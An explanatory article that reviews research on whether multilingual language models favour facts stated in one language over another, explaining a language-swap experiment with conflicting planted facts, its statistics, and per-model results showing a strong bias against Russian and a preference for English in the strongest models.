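# Language bias in multilingual language models: whether a fact is trusted more in one language than in another

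## How a model comes to face conflicting facts in several languages

Language bias in multilingual language models is a tendency to accept information in one language over equivalent information in another. It matters most when two texts contradict each other and the model repeats only one of them. "Trust" here describes a model's behaviour when it repeats, cites or accepts a text's version of a fact.

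A corporate dispute in June 2020 shows how sources in different languages can come to contradict each other. Arm, the British chip designer, announced that it had replaced Allen Wu, the chief executive of its joint venture Arm China, with two interim co-chiefs, Ken Phua and Phil Tang. Arm China replied in Chinese, on its WeChat account, that Wu still held the job. CGTN's *SoftBank's Arm at loggerheads with Chinese venture over CEO* (2020) reports both claims, and KrASIA's *SoftBank's Arm fires China head but unit says otherwise* gives Arm China's position in English as "Allen Wu will continue his responsibility and role as Chairman and CEO". An English news report that relied on Arm would name Phua and Tang, and a Chinese one that relied on the joint venture would name Wu. Suppose a user gives a language model both reports and asks who heads Arm China. The model can name Wu, name Phua and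 Tang, or explain that the companies disagree. The explanation would be the most useful answer, but models seldom give it.

### Stored knowledge, context and search

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. A multilingual model is trained on text in many languages, so it can take a question in Turkish, read a report in German and answer in Turkish. Much of the training text comes from the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the usual size of a training set as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, and describes Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages, as the foundation for most training sets.

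A model's stored knowledge, which papers also call parametric memory, is what its parameters retain from training and what it can answer from without reading any documents. This knowledge ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, which the beginner's guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) attributes to the length of the training process. A model with a cutoff in early 2020 would name Allen Wu as head of Arm China, even years later, unless someone gave it newer information.

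Newer information reaches the model through its context, the text it receives along with the request. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and any retrieved documents as context. Reading the context does not change the model's parameters.

Many AI search products fill the context automatically, by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The process starts with a search. An embedding model, which is a separate and smaller network, turns the question and every document in the collection into vectors, long lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For a question vector q and a document vector d, the system computes the cosine of the angle between them:

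cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system sorts the documents by this score and keeps the best. Many systems then rerank these with another model, which processes the question and each document together and is slower but better at judging relevance. The top few documents go into the context, and the language model writes an answer from them. In most products, it also adds citations to the documents it presents as its sources.

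Language can affect each of these steps. The Chinese report on Arm China might never reach the shortlist, or it might be dropped in the reranking. If it does reach the context, the model might still follow the English report, or it might take its answer from the Chinese report but cite a different source. In *Faux Polyglot*, an early experiment on language preference in RAG, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) measured search and answer-writing separately because a one-sided answer does not show which step made it one-sided.

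### Where the contradiction can sit

When two versions of a fact conflict, each can be in the model's context or in its parameters. Xu and colleagues classify knowledge conflicts by where the two versions are, and more recent work such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) has kept this classification.

Xu and colleagues use the term inter-context conflict for cases where both versions are in the context, as with the reports on Arm China. They trace it to misinformation and to outdated pages that appear beside newer ones. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides such conflicts into six types, including misinformation, temporal conflicts and conflicts of perspective. The Arm China case is hard to place among them. Arm and its fellow shareholder Hopu maintained that Wu had lost the post on 4 June, which would make the WeChat statement false. Arm China pointed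 to its status as an independent company under Chinese law, and on that reading the disagreement is about who had the power to dismiss Wu, which a model cannot settle by reading the two texts more carefully.

A document can also contradict what the model has stored, which is called context-memory conflict. A model whose training ended before June 2020 has stored Wu as chief executive, which the English report contradicts. The model should follow the report because it is newer, but should keep to its stored knowledge if the report is a forgery. In several experiments cited in the survey, models favoured whichever document agreed with their stored knowledge. So if the model in the Arm China example answers "Wu", it may have followed the Chinese report, or it may have followed its own memory, which the Chinese report confirms. Experimenters avoid this ambiguity by inventing facts. Sharma and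 colleagues wrote documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, which no model could have seen in training.

In the remaining possibility, intra-memory conflict, the model is given no documents and answers differently when questions mean the same thing, such as one question asked in two languages. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to conflicting information in the training data. If the Chinese pages in that data mostly named Wu and the English pages mostly named Phua and Tang, a model might well answer Wu in Chinese and Phua and Tang in English. Xu and colleagues conclude that models hold partly distinct sets of knowledge for different languages. Part of their evidence comes from work on knowledge editing, in which researchers alter a single fact in a trained model's parameters. A fact edited in one language does not carry over easily to others. They also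 cite a comparison of several models in which the larger ones were no more consistent across languages than the smaller ones.

### How much text each language has

A high-resource language has a great deal of text available for training, and a low-resource language has little. There is no fixed boundary between the two. Sharma and colleagues counted English, German and Chinese as higher-resource and Arabic and Hindi as lower-resource, but Arabic and Hindi have much more text than Javanese. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, a multilingual web collection often used for training, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, and that the text in languages like Javanese is also much noisier.

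Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it from the models' output. They had each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt, identified each passage's language, and used the proportions as a proxy for the training text. The table compares their estimates for three families of open models with their sample of Common Crawl and with each language's share of websites in August 2026, from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

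| Language | Websites | Common Crawl sample | Llama 3.1 (est.) | Gemma 3 (est.) | Qwen 3 (est.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 49.5% | 43.0% | 92.3% | 74.9% | 73.4% |
| German | 5.9% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Russian | 3.4% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 22.8% |

English makes up a little under half of the web and an estimated three quarters or more of what these models learned from. The training estimates are rough. Takase and Honda could check them against a published mix only for Llama 2, where the rank correlation was 0.77 for one model size and 0.80 for another (1 would be perfect agreement). Rank correlation also tests only the order of the languages, not their percentages, but the differences are too large for this to matter much. A language's resource level depends on the measure and the model, so a claim that models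 favour high-resource languages should specify both. For example, Chinese has a smaller share of websites than Russian, but nearly forty times Russian's share of the estimated training text in Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Ability, question language and source language

Models tend to be less capable in languages that appear less in their training data. Takase and Honda gave several models the same school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Qwen3-32B solved 95.6% of them in English, 86.4% in Russian and 74.4% in Swahili.

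A model can seem to distrust a language when it just reads that language poorly. Suppose a model is given an English report and a Swahili report that name different chief executives, and it cannot understand the Swahili one. It will name the person in the English report because that is the only report it can use. Giving the model the Swahili report alone and asking the same question tests for this. If it now gives the right name, poor comprehension is at least not the whole explanation. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) reports a check of this kind on twelve models, using news text in five languages. The models tended to favor information in the other languages over information in Russian, yet they showed no corresponding failure to find facts when all the text was Russian.

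A model may also answer differently depending on the question language, the language in which the user asks. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with four users who ask a system the same question in English, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. The system has documents in only the first three languages. The English, Chinese and Hindi speakers each get an answer from the document in their own language, while the Arabic speaker gets the answer from the document in the language with the most resources.

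Such differences have several possible causes. If there are no documents in the context, they can come from stored knowledge that varies between languages. In a RAG system, the search may have returned different documents to different users, so that the model saw only one version each time. Or the model may have had both versions in its context and adopted the one in the user's language, which is own-language preference. A model that always did this would answer an English question about Arm China with Phua and Tang, and a Chinese one with Wu. Averaged over all users, neither language would be favored, yet no user would learn what the other report contained. Averaging over question languages can therefore hide a strong effect, and testing in only one question language can make own-language preference look like a general preference for, say, English.

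In the strict sense, source-language bias is a model's tendency to adopt information that reaches it in one language over equivalent information in another, other things being equal. This means that the model can read both texts, the question stays the same, and the texts are equally good evidence. Östling and Kurfalı get close to these conditions by planting invented sentences in real news articles. In one of their set-ups, two sentences name different men as chief executive of the same made-up company, one in Chinese, for example, and the other in English. They then swap the languages of the two sentences. If the model picks the man named in Chinese both times, it has followed the language and not the name.

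The condition that other things be equal matters here because language is only one influence among many. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* found that models consistently favour evidence that comes earlier in the context. The experiments in Xu and colleagues' survey also showed a preference for answers that more of the documents support, and for information about better-known people and things. A model that picks the English report on Arm China may have done so because that report came first. Something other than language also determined the answer in most of Östling and Kurfalı's comparisons.

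### Why a translation should carry the same weight

To call an unequal treatment of languages a bias is to assume that equal treatment would be correct. Xu and colleagues take this as a principle: what is true does not depend on the form of words that expresses it. A short calculation gives the reason. How far a report should move a reader depends on how much likelier the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule states this exactly:

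odds after the report = odds before it × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

A newspaper for which that last ratio is 9 is nine times as likely to print that Wu is chief executive when he is as when he is not. A faithful translation of its article also has a ratio of 9, because it relies on the same reporting. If an independent and equally reliable newspaper reports the opposite, its ratio is 1/9, the product of the two ratios is 1, and the reader's odds return to where they started. A model that regularly favors the English article is treating that article's ratio as the larger one, even though translation does not change the ratio.

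A model that gives two languages equal weight should not change its answer when only the language changes. It does not have to choose each language half the time. If one newspaper is more reliable than the other, the model should prefer that newspaper's version, whichever language it is in.

The argument holds only for translations that preserve the content, which machine translation sometimes fails to do. Östling and Kurfalı abandoned the first translation system they tried because its output was poor in some of their languages. The argument also applies only when the reader already knows a text's origin. Outside the laboratory, the language of a text can be a clue to who wrote it and how close they were to the events. Whether a model may legitimately use that clue is a separate question.

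## How swapping languages isolates the bias

Östling and Kurfalı swap the languages of the two statements so that other influences, such as the order of the statements, are not mistaken for a language bias. They had measured how strong those influences can be in an earlier English-only experiment.

### The English-only experiment

The earlier experiment adapts the needle in a haystack, a common test of long-context reading. A tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long body of unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three conflicting needles in about 5,000 words of English Wikipedia. For the question "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?", one needle gave Dralveth, another Fyrundell and another Zequarith. The country and all three names are invented, and nothing in the text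 made one answer better than the others.

They built 1,764 versions by changing the order of the needles, how often each appeared, where they stood in the text, the subject of the question and the subject of the surrounding article. They then estimated how far each change moved a model's choice. Their statistical method, conditional logistic regression, gives each needle a weight w and takes the probability of choosing needle i to be its share of the total:

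P(i) = w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + w_3)

With equal weights, each needle has a probability of one third. In Llama-3.1-8B, stating a needle five times instead of once multiplied its weight by 63. If the needles are otherwise equal, that raises its probability to 63/65, or 97%. In the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the factor was 2.3, which gives a probability of 54%.

Position also affected the weight a needle received, but not in a consistent direction. When all three needles were together at the start of the text, Qwen2.5-32B gave the second nearly eight times the weight of the first, while Llama-3.3-70B gave it half as much weight as the first. The form of a meaningless name had an effect too. On the geography question, Llama-3.1-8B gave Dralveth about twelve times the weight of Zequarith, while Qwen2.5-3B favoured Zequarith. Changing the subject of the question could reverse which name a model favoured.

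These figures come from the probabilities the models assigned to each name. When Kurfalı and Östling had the models write an answer instead, the written answer matched the most probable name only 68% of the time on average. But repetition and the form of the name still affected the choice. The multilingual study uses written answers, which are what a user would see.

Suppose a haystack contains a Chinese article naming Delcroft as the long-time chief executive of an invented company, and an English article naming Ashwren. The model answers Delcroft. It may favour Chinese, but it may just as well favour the name Delcroft, the position of the Chinese article in the haystack, or the wording of the sentence that gives the name. Even a thousand such haystacks would not show whether the model favours Chinese if the Chinese article always named Delcroft.

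### Running the conflict twice

For the multilingual version, Östling and Kurfalı machine-translated real English-language news articles into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They invented bands, newspapers, companies and organisations, with names such as Cinderfax and Teraluxis. Their four questions ask for a band's original lead vocalist, a newspaper's editor, a company's long-time chief executive and an organisation's chairman.

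Each bilingual haystack holds up to 34 articles in two languages. Each conflicting sentence goes into an article on a fitting subject, written in the same language as the sentence. The remaining articles divide evenly and more or less at random between the two languages. The haystacks range from 1,000 to about 25,000 words, counted in English. The question follows the haystack, with an instruction to answer with only the person's full name.

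The second haystack has the same articles in the same order and the same names in the same places, but the two conflicting statements swap languages. The two haystacks form a contrastive pair. In the example, haystack A has Delcroft in Chinese and Ashwren in English, and haystack B has the reverse.

| Answer to haystack A | Answer to haystack B | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delcroft | Ashwren | Chinese wins twice |
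| Ashwren | Delcroft | English wins twice |
| Delcroft | Delcroft | The same name wins twice |
| Ashwren | Ashwren | The same name wins twice |
| Neither name, in A or B or both | | Retrieval fails |

If the model answers Delcroft both times, language was too weak to change the answer, and the name, the position or the wording decided it. A preference for earlier articles can have this effect because Delcroft's article has the same place in both haystacks. Östling and Kurfalı exclude these cases and the retrieval failures, and compare only the decisive pairs, in which the model chooses the answer written in the same language both times.

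An answer that gives both names favours neither language. The instruction to give only a full name discourages such answers. Without it, GPT-5.2 named both people in 1,113 of 3,000 answers on the shortest haystacks.

A little algebra shows what the swap cancels. Let n be the combined pull towards Delcroft from name, position and wording, and let c be the pull towards Chinese over English. In haystack A, where Delcroft is the Chinese name, the total pull towards Delcroft is n + c. In haystack B it is n − c. The model answers Delcroft when the total is above zero, so Chinese wins twice when

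n + c > 0 and n − c < 0, which means c > |n|

English wins twice when −c > |n|, and the same name wins twice when |n| is larger than |c|. The other influences can therefore prevent a decisive pair, but they cannot bias one towards Chinese or English. The method also misses weak biases. A model that mildly prefers Chinese but has strong preferences among names will keep giving the same name, which hides its preference for Chinese.

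Chance can also produce decisive pairs. A model that picked one of the two names at random would switch names in half of all contrastive pairs, but Chinese would win about as many of these as English. The evidence of bias is therefore the imbalance between the two languages' wins, rather than the number of decisive pairs.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, faced a similar problem when they tested whether models favour, say, a government agency over a social media user. They also invented the facts and ran every conflict twice, but they reversed the order of the two statements rather than their languages. As a baseline, they used the same conflict with no sources named, then measured how far the probability of an answer moved when they added the source labels. This method can detect a shift too small to change the answer. A test of language bias can only compare one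 language with another, because every text is in some language and so there is no such baseline.

### How many comparisons there are

Five languages form ten pairs. For each of these, Östling and Kurfalı combine the four questions with six pairs of names:

4 questions × 6 name pairs × 10 language pairs = 240 contrastive pairs

Each contrastive pair needs two haystacks, for a total of 480 per model, as Kurfalı (2026) reports in *Conflict Blindness*. Each language pair has 24 contrastive pairs, and the experimenters ask every question in all five languages, which gives 24 × 5 = 120 comparisons per language pair for each model and haystack length. Across five lengths and twelve models, the bilingual part of the experiment produces 144,000 answers.

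In the longest haystacks, GPT-5-mini produced 97 decisive pairs between English and Russian out of a possible 120, so the same language won twice in 81% of its comparisons between the two. English won 93 of the decisive pairs and Russian 4. Östling and Kurfalı infer that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but they compare the 97 with a maximum of 1,200, which is the total for all ten language pairs. The 81% is an extreme case, since the share across all models and language pairs at this length is about 32%.

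### Testing whether a split is more than chance

If a model had no preference between two languages, each decisive pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. The binomial test calculates how often n tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the observed split. When the more successful language has won k of n decisive pairs,

p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the factor of 2 accounts for an equally lopsided split in the other direction. For GPT-5-mini's 93 wins against 4, p is about 5 × 10⁻²³, which is too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. In the longest haystacks, GPT-5.2 chose Chinese over Russian 39 times and Russian over Chinese 23 times, which gives a p of 0.056. This is only weak evidence of a preference, because a model with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about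 once in eighteen attempts.

Testing these splits for ten language pairs and twelve models takes 120 tests at each haystack length. About six would give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if no model were biased. Östling and Kurfalı therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 120 tests, the threshold would be about 0.0004.

Testing models one at a time does not show whether they share a preference. For this, Östling and Kurfalı use a hierarchical model, a statistical model that estimates individual biases and their common centre together. Every combination of language pair, question language and language model has its own bias b, which sets the probability that the first language of the pair wins a decisive pair:

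P(first language wins) = σ(b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

The individual biases for a language pair vary around a shared bias B, with standard deviation s:

b ~ Normal(B, s)

The method keeps a combination's estimate near B when there are few decisive pairs to estimate it from, and the estimate can move further away when there are many. The main result is a 95% credible interval for B, the range that contains the shared bias with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. Östling and Kurfalı fit the model separately for each haystack length.

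B is the log-odds, or natural logarithm of the odds, that the first language wins, so zero means even odds. The odds are e^B, and the probability is e^B/(e^B + 1). For Chinese against Russian in the longest haystacks, the interval for B runs from 2.54 to 4.17, which Kurfalı converts to odds of e^2.54 ≈ 12.7 and e^4.17 ≈ 64.7. The probabilities are therefore 12.7/13.7 = 93% and 64.7/65.7 = 98%. For German against English, the interval runs from −0.62 to 0.79, or from 35% to 69%, so it is unclear whether the models favour either language. These percentages cover only decisive pairs, so a language could win 93% of them and still determine only a small share of a model's answers.

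### What the swap leaves uncontrolled

Swapping languages does not separate bias from poor reading, so Östling and Kurfalı also ran their single-language check, using twelve haystacks per language with one needle in each. In the longest haystacks, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found the needle every time in every language, so poor reading does not explain their choices. Some of the smaller models did worse. At the same length, Yi-1.5-9B found the Russian needle in only 2 of 48 attempts when asked in Chinese, German, English or Russian, so its preference for other languages there may be mostly a failure to read. Its results on short haystacks are more informative, because it seldom failed to find a name in them.

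Swapping the languages also changes the language of the article around the conflicting sentence, so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for Chinese sentences from a preference for any sentence in a Chinese article. This hardly matters to someone using a search product, because each document it retrieves is usually in one language throughout, but it matters more for explaining the bias. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) points out that translation also changes wording, length and the division of text into tokens. The number of tokens before each needle can therefore change even though the order of the articles is fixed.

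The English articles are originals and the others are machine translations in both halves of every contrastive pair, so the swap does not remove this difference. Models often prefer machine-translated text. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare human-written texts with machine-translated versions in 30 languages. It tended to prefer the translations, strongly in low-resource languages and only slightly in high-resource ones. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) reports a similar tendency in Swedish, even though Swedish is not a low-resource language. Both studies concern which wording a model prefers, and it is uncertain whether the preference extends to which fact it repeats. If it does, the swap understates how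 well English would do against articles originally written in the other languages.

Comparisons between two translated languages, such as Chinese and Russian, avoid this imbalance, though one translation may still be better than the other. But they don't show how models treat text originally written in those languages. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that simple classifiers can recognise a translation and identify its source language. The Chinese articles in the experiment probably contain traces of English that a Chinese newspaper's own reporting would not.

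Swapping languages does not control for wording, but Kumar's audit of stereotypes in ten models did. He compared each English test item with its translations and also with reworded English versions, most of them made by translating the item into another language and back. An item's score in English correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording and at 0.23 with its score after translation, so much of the instability appeared without any change of language. The same control would work for conflicting facts. One statement would appear in an original English article and the other in an English article that had been translated into Chinese and back, and then the two statements would be exchanged. If a model favoured the original article as strongly as it favours English over Chinese, the wording would explain the preference.

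The range of facts is narrow as well. All four questions ask who held a position, and all the answers are men with English-sounding surnames. Such names may fit an English article better than a Russian one. The swap cannot cancel any such effect, because it would apply to both names. Results might also differ for dates, prices or casualty figures, which the experiment does not include.

The remaining difficulty is statistical. The 120 comparisons for a language pair come from 24 conflicts, each with the question in five languages, and answers about the same conflict tend to resemble one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter with MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for a model's score. Allowing for the repeated problems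 raises it to 1.62. A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) cites, expresses the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers about each conflict and ρ is the correlation between them. With five answers and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 120 comparisons contain as much information as 40 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, the design effect is 5, and they contain only as much as 24.

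The most lopsided counts remain significant even in that worst case, but closer ones do not. Dividing GPT-5-mini's 93 and 4 by five gives roughly 19 wins against 1, with a p-value of 0.00004. The same model chose German over Chinese 40 times and Chinese over German 17 times, for a p-value of 0.003, but dividing those counts by five gives about 8 against 3, and the p-value rises to 0.23. The true p-value lies somewhere between those for the full and divided counts, because the question language does change some of the answers.

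The hierarchical model still has this problem because it includes a bias for each question language but no term for the individual conflict, so it treats five answers about one conflict as separate evidence. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a remedy called a random intercept, an extra quantity shared by all results from the same cluster of related questions. Adding one here would change the formula to σ(b + u), with one value of u for each conflict.

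Adding models does not make up for having few conflicts, because all twelve were given the same translations. A clumsy Russian sentence could make Russian lose in all of them. Kumar dealt with the same problem by averaging each item's result over the models before running statistical tests. Östling and Kurfalı treat the models as independent because their earlier study found large differences within model families. The Qwen2.5 models in that study did differ widely, but the Llama models made similar choices to one another, and so did the two Gemma models. More questions and a second set of translations would strengthen the findings more than another dozen models.

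## Which languages win when two sources disagree

The twelve models in Östling and Kurfalı's experiment nearly always gave one name and did not mention that another article gave a different one. Only 85 of their 28,800 answers on the shortest haystacks, which were about 1,000 words long, contained both names. GPT-5.2, the most capable model in the sample, never gave both names in its 2,400 answers.

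### Unreported conflicts

Kurfalı calls this behaviour conflict blindness and distinguishes it from hallucination, in which the answer has no support in the text. In conflict blindness, one article supports the answer, but the model leaves out the article that contradicts it. A user who checks the answer against the supporting article will find nothing wrong.

Even when both statements were in the same language, the models gave both names in only 45 of 7,200 answers (under 1%) on the shortest haystacks. The mixture of languages therefore does not explain why they rarely gave both.

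The instruction to answer with only the full name partly explains why the models gave one name instead of both. Removing it raised the number of GPT-5.2's answers with both names from 2 to 1,113 out of 3,000 on the shortest haystacks (about 1,000 words), counting single-language and bilingual ones together. The model still gave a single name in the other 1,887. Also without the instruction, GPT-5-nano gave both names in 12% of its answers on the shortest haystacks and in 0.4% on 25,000-word haystacks.

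Kurfalı lists three possible explanations. The network may never represent the conflict, it may represent the conflict and later lose it, or it may represent the conflict but something else, such as repetition or language, may override it. The first is unlikely for the 1,113 answers in which GPT-5.2 gave both names without the instruction. The instruction came after the articles, and a language model processes text in order, so removing the instruction could not have changed how the model processed the articles. The model must also have had both names available when it was given the instruction and wrote only one.

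Longer haystacks made the models more likely to give neither name, but no more likely to report the conflict. At 25,000 words, 27 of the 28,800 answers contained both names and 4,378 contained neither, up from 255 at 1,000 words. Yi-1.5-9B and Mistral-NeMo produced more than half of those 4,378 answers.

Models do much better when their task is to look for contradictions. *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), by Kensho, the AI arm of the financial data company S&P Global, describes a test in which financial experts edited real documents, such as company filings and bond disclosures, so that they contradicted themselves. Asked to list every inconsistency, GPT-5 found 64% of the planted ones and the newer GPT-5.5 found 76%. Length mattered here too. GPT-5.5 found 92% in the relatively short reports of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and 60%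 in the much longer bond disclosures.

GPT-5-mini was tested in both experiments. It found 51% of the planted inconsistencies in Kensho's documents, which have a median length of 35,000 tokens. In Östling and Kurfalı's longest haystacks, which are about as long, it gave both names in 12 of 2,400 answers, or 0.5%. The tests differed in more than the instruction. Kensho used single documents instead of collections of news articles, and Östling and Kurfalı set their models to do as little step-by-step reasoning as possible before answering. Still, a gap this wide suggests the model can often find a contradiction that it would not mention unprompted.

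Asking a model to find contradictions also produces false alarms. GPT-5 reported many inconsistencies that the experts had not planted. Experts who reviewed a set of these judged more than half to be real errors in the original documents, but about a third were not errors or even close to errors.

### The average over twelve models

The models almost always answer with only one of the two versions, so it matters whether language affects which one. The table gives Östling and Kurfalı's pooled estimates for the shortest and longest haystacks, converted from log-odds to percentages. Each range is a 95% credible interval for how often the first language wins a decisive pair, averaged over the models and the five question languages. If a range includes 50%, it is unclear which language wins more often.

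| Languages | 1,000 words | 25,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese over Russian | 93–98% | 93–98% |
| English over Russian | 94–98% | 88–97% |
| German over Russian | 92–98% | 85–97% |
| Turkish over Russian | 91–98% | 92–98% |
| English over German | 71–91% | 31–65% |
| English over Turkish | 66–88% | 27–61% |
| Chinese over English | 34–65% | 49–78% |
| Chinese over German | 43–74% | 53–82% |
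| Chinese over Turkish | 47–76% | 43–76% |
| German over Turkish | 48–78% | 29–65% |

The bias against Russian is by far the clearest result. Russian loses to all four other languages at all five haystack lengths, and in each of these twenty comparisons, the interval for its loss rate among decisive pairs lies at or above 85%.

Poor reading of Russian contributes to this in some models but not in others. In the single-language check on the longest haystacks, Ministral-8B found the Russian needle in all 60 attempts, yet Russian won only 41 of its 226 decisive pairs in bilingual haystacks of the same length. Qwen3-4B found the Russian needle in only 45 of 60 attempts, so Russian's 4 wins and 181 losses in that model probably overstate the bias.

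The other preferences depend on length. English is clearly ahead of German and Turkish at 1,000 words. At 2,500 words only its lead over Turkish is still clear, and at 10,000 words none of the six comparisons without Russian has a clear winner. Chinese moves ahead at 25,000 words, where Östling and Kurfalı see strong evidence that models prefer it to German and English. That seems too confident, because the interval against English includes 50% and the interval against German only just excludes it. Both intervals are also likely to be too narrow, because the statistical model counts each conflict five times.

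### Chinese-made and Western-made models

To test whether models favour the main language of the country that produced them, Östling and Kurfalı estimated the biases separately for the three Chinese-made models (GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-4B and Yi-1.5-9B) and the nine from the United States, Canada and France. On the longest haystacks, the Chinese-made models preferred Chinese to English in about 80% of decisive pairs (log-odds of 1.4), compared with 57% for the Western-made models (log-odds of 0.3). Both groups disfavoured Russian, the Chinese-made models more strongly.

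The country of origin looks less important when each model is considered separately. Five of the nine Western-made models also chose Chinese over English more often than the reverse, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, by 48 to 7, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, by 54 to 11. These five chose Chinese in 74% to 87% of the decisive pairs against English, compared with 70% to 81% for the three Chinese-made models. Mistral-NeMo split evenly, 12 to 12. The lower Western average comes mostly from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which strongly favoured English, and from Cohere's Command R7B, which leaned the same way.

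A real effect of origin would also be hard to detect with only three Chinese-made models, all of them small. The only difference between the groups that reaches 99% confidence is in the choice between Turkish and Russian, and its estimated size is meaningless. The Chinese-made models chose Turkish 69 times and never chose Russian, so the estimated log-odds had no limit and rose to 79.9, or odds of about 5 × 10³⁴ to 1.

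### The strongest models favour English

Eight of the twelve models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and each model has a similar weight in the pooled estimates, so the averages mostly describe small models. The next table shows how often each language won its decisive pairs in each model on the longest haystacks, calculated from Östling and Kurfalı's counts. The last column gives the share of each model's 1,200 comparisons that were decisive.

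| Model | Chinese | German | English | Russian | Turkish | Decisive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 63% | 90% | 24% | 33% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 68% | 86% | 12% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 81% | 36% | 29% | 18% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82% | 46% | 56% | 16% | 63% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 79% | 79% | 55% | 7% | 54% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 61% | 37% | 19% | 72% | 40% |
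| Command R7B | 51% | 51% | 61% | 36% | 59% | 36% |
| Ministral-8B | 78% | 60% | 47% | 18% | 69% | 31% |
| Mistral-NeMo | 73% | 44% | 71% | 17% | 37% | 15% |
| GLM-4-9B | 85% | 55% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 77% | 47% | 2% | 69% | 32% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 85% | 43% | 36% | 0% | 44% | 10% |

In GPT-5.2, English won 273 decisive pairs and lost 29. It beat Chinese 72 to 5, Turkish 71 to 5, Russian 80 to 6 and German 50 to 13. The repeated conflicts cannot explain a preference this strong. Dividing the English-Chinese counts by five, the worst case, still leaves English ahead by about 14 to 1 (p = 0.001).

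GPT-5-nano belongs to the same family as GPT-5.2 but has nearly the opposite preferences. In GPT-5-nano's decisive pairs, English won 54 and lost 133, while Turkish won 154 and lost 22. Averaging over models that differ this much can make them look neutral even when few of them are. For example, the pooled interval for English against Turkish at 25,000 words is 27–61%, which suggests no preference, but it combines results from GPT-5.2, which favored English 71 to 5, and GPT-5-nano, which favored Turkish 45 to 5.

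Russian has the lowest share in every row of the table, but the margin varies widely. In GPT-5.2, it lost to Chinese by only 39 to 23 and to Turkish by 34 to 25, and either gap could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 is therefore better described as biased towards English than as biased against Russian. GPT-5-mini shows both biases, since Russian also lost heavily to Chinese (62 to 14) and Turkish (57 to 15). In Command R7B, Russian and English were almost level, at 31 to 29.

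The per-model counts also show that the pooled shift away from English and towards Chinese on longer inputs comes from the weaker models. The two strongest models show no sign of it. English won 90% of its decisive pairs on both the shortest and the longest haystacks in GPT-5.2, and 84% and 86% in GPT-5-mini. Its share fell in nine of the other ten models, for example from 74% to 37% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 77% to 36% in Yi-1.5-9B, and hardly changed in the tenth, Gemma-3-4B.

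### How often language decides the answer

Östling and Kurfalı wrongly conclude that factors other than language decide at least 90% of cases, because they divide by 1,200 instead of 120. With the correct denominator, language decided up to 81% of GPT-5-mini's comparisons between English and Russian on the longest haystacks and up to 87% (104 of 120) on the shortest. Kurfalı's slides from June 2026, which list the paper as under review, neither repeat nor correct the 90% figure.

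Over all ten language pairs, GPT-5.2 had 649 decisive pairs out of 1,200 (54%) on the longest haystacks. Across the twelve models, the share was 32% on the longest haystacks and 42% on the shortest. Yi-1.5-9B and Mistral-NeMo had low shares on the longest haystacks partly because they often failed to find either name, which left fewer pairs that language could decide.

These shares are upper limits, because chance also produces decisive pairs. A rough lower limit comes from assuming that chance gives each language in a pair the same number of wins, and cancelling as many as possible. If English beats Chinese 72 to 5, chance could account for the 5 Chinese wins and 5 of the English ones, which leaves 67 that need another explanation:

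72 − 5 = 67, and 67 / 120 = 56%

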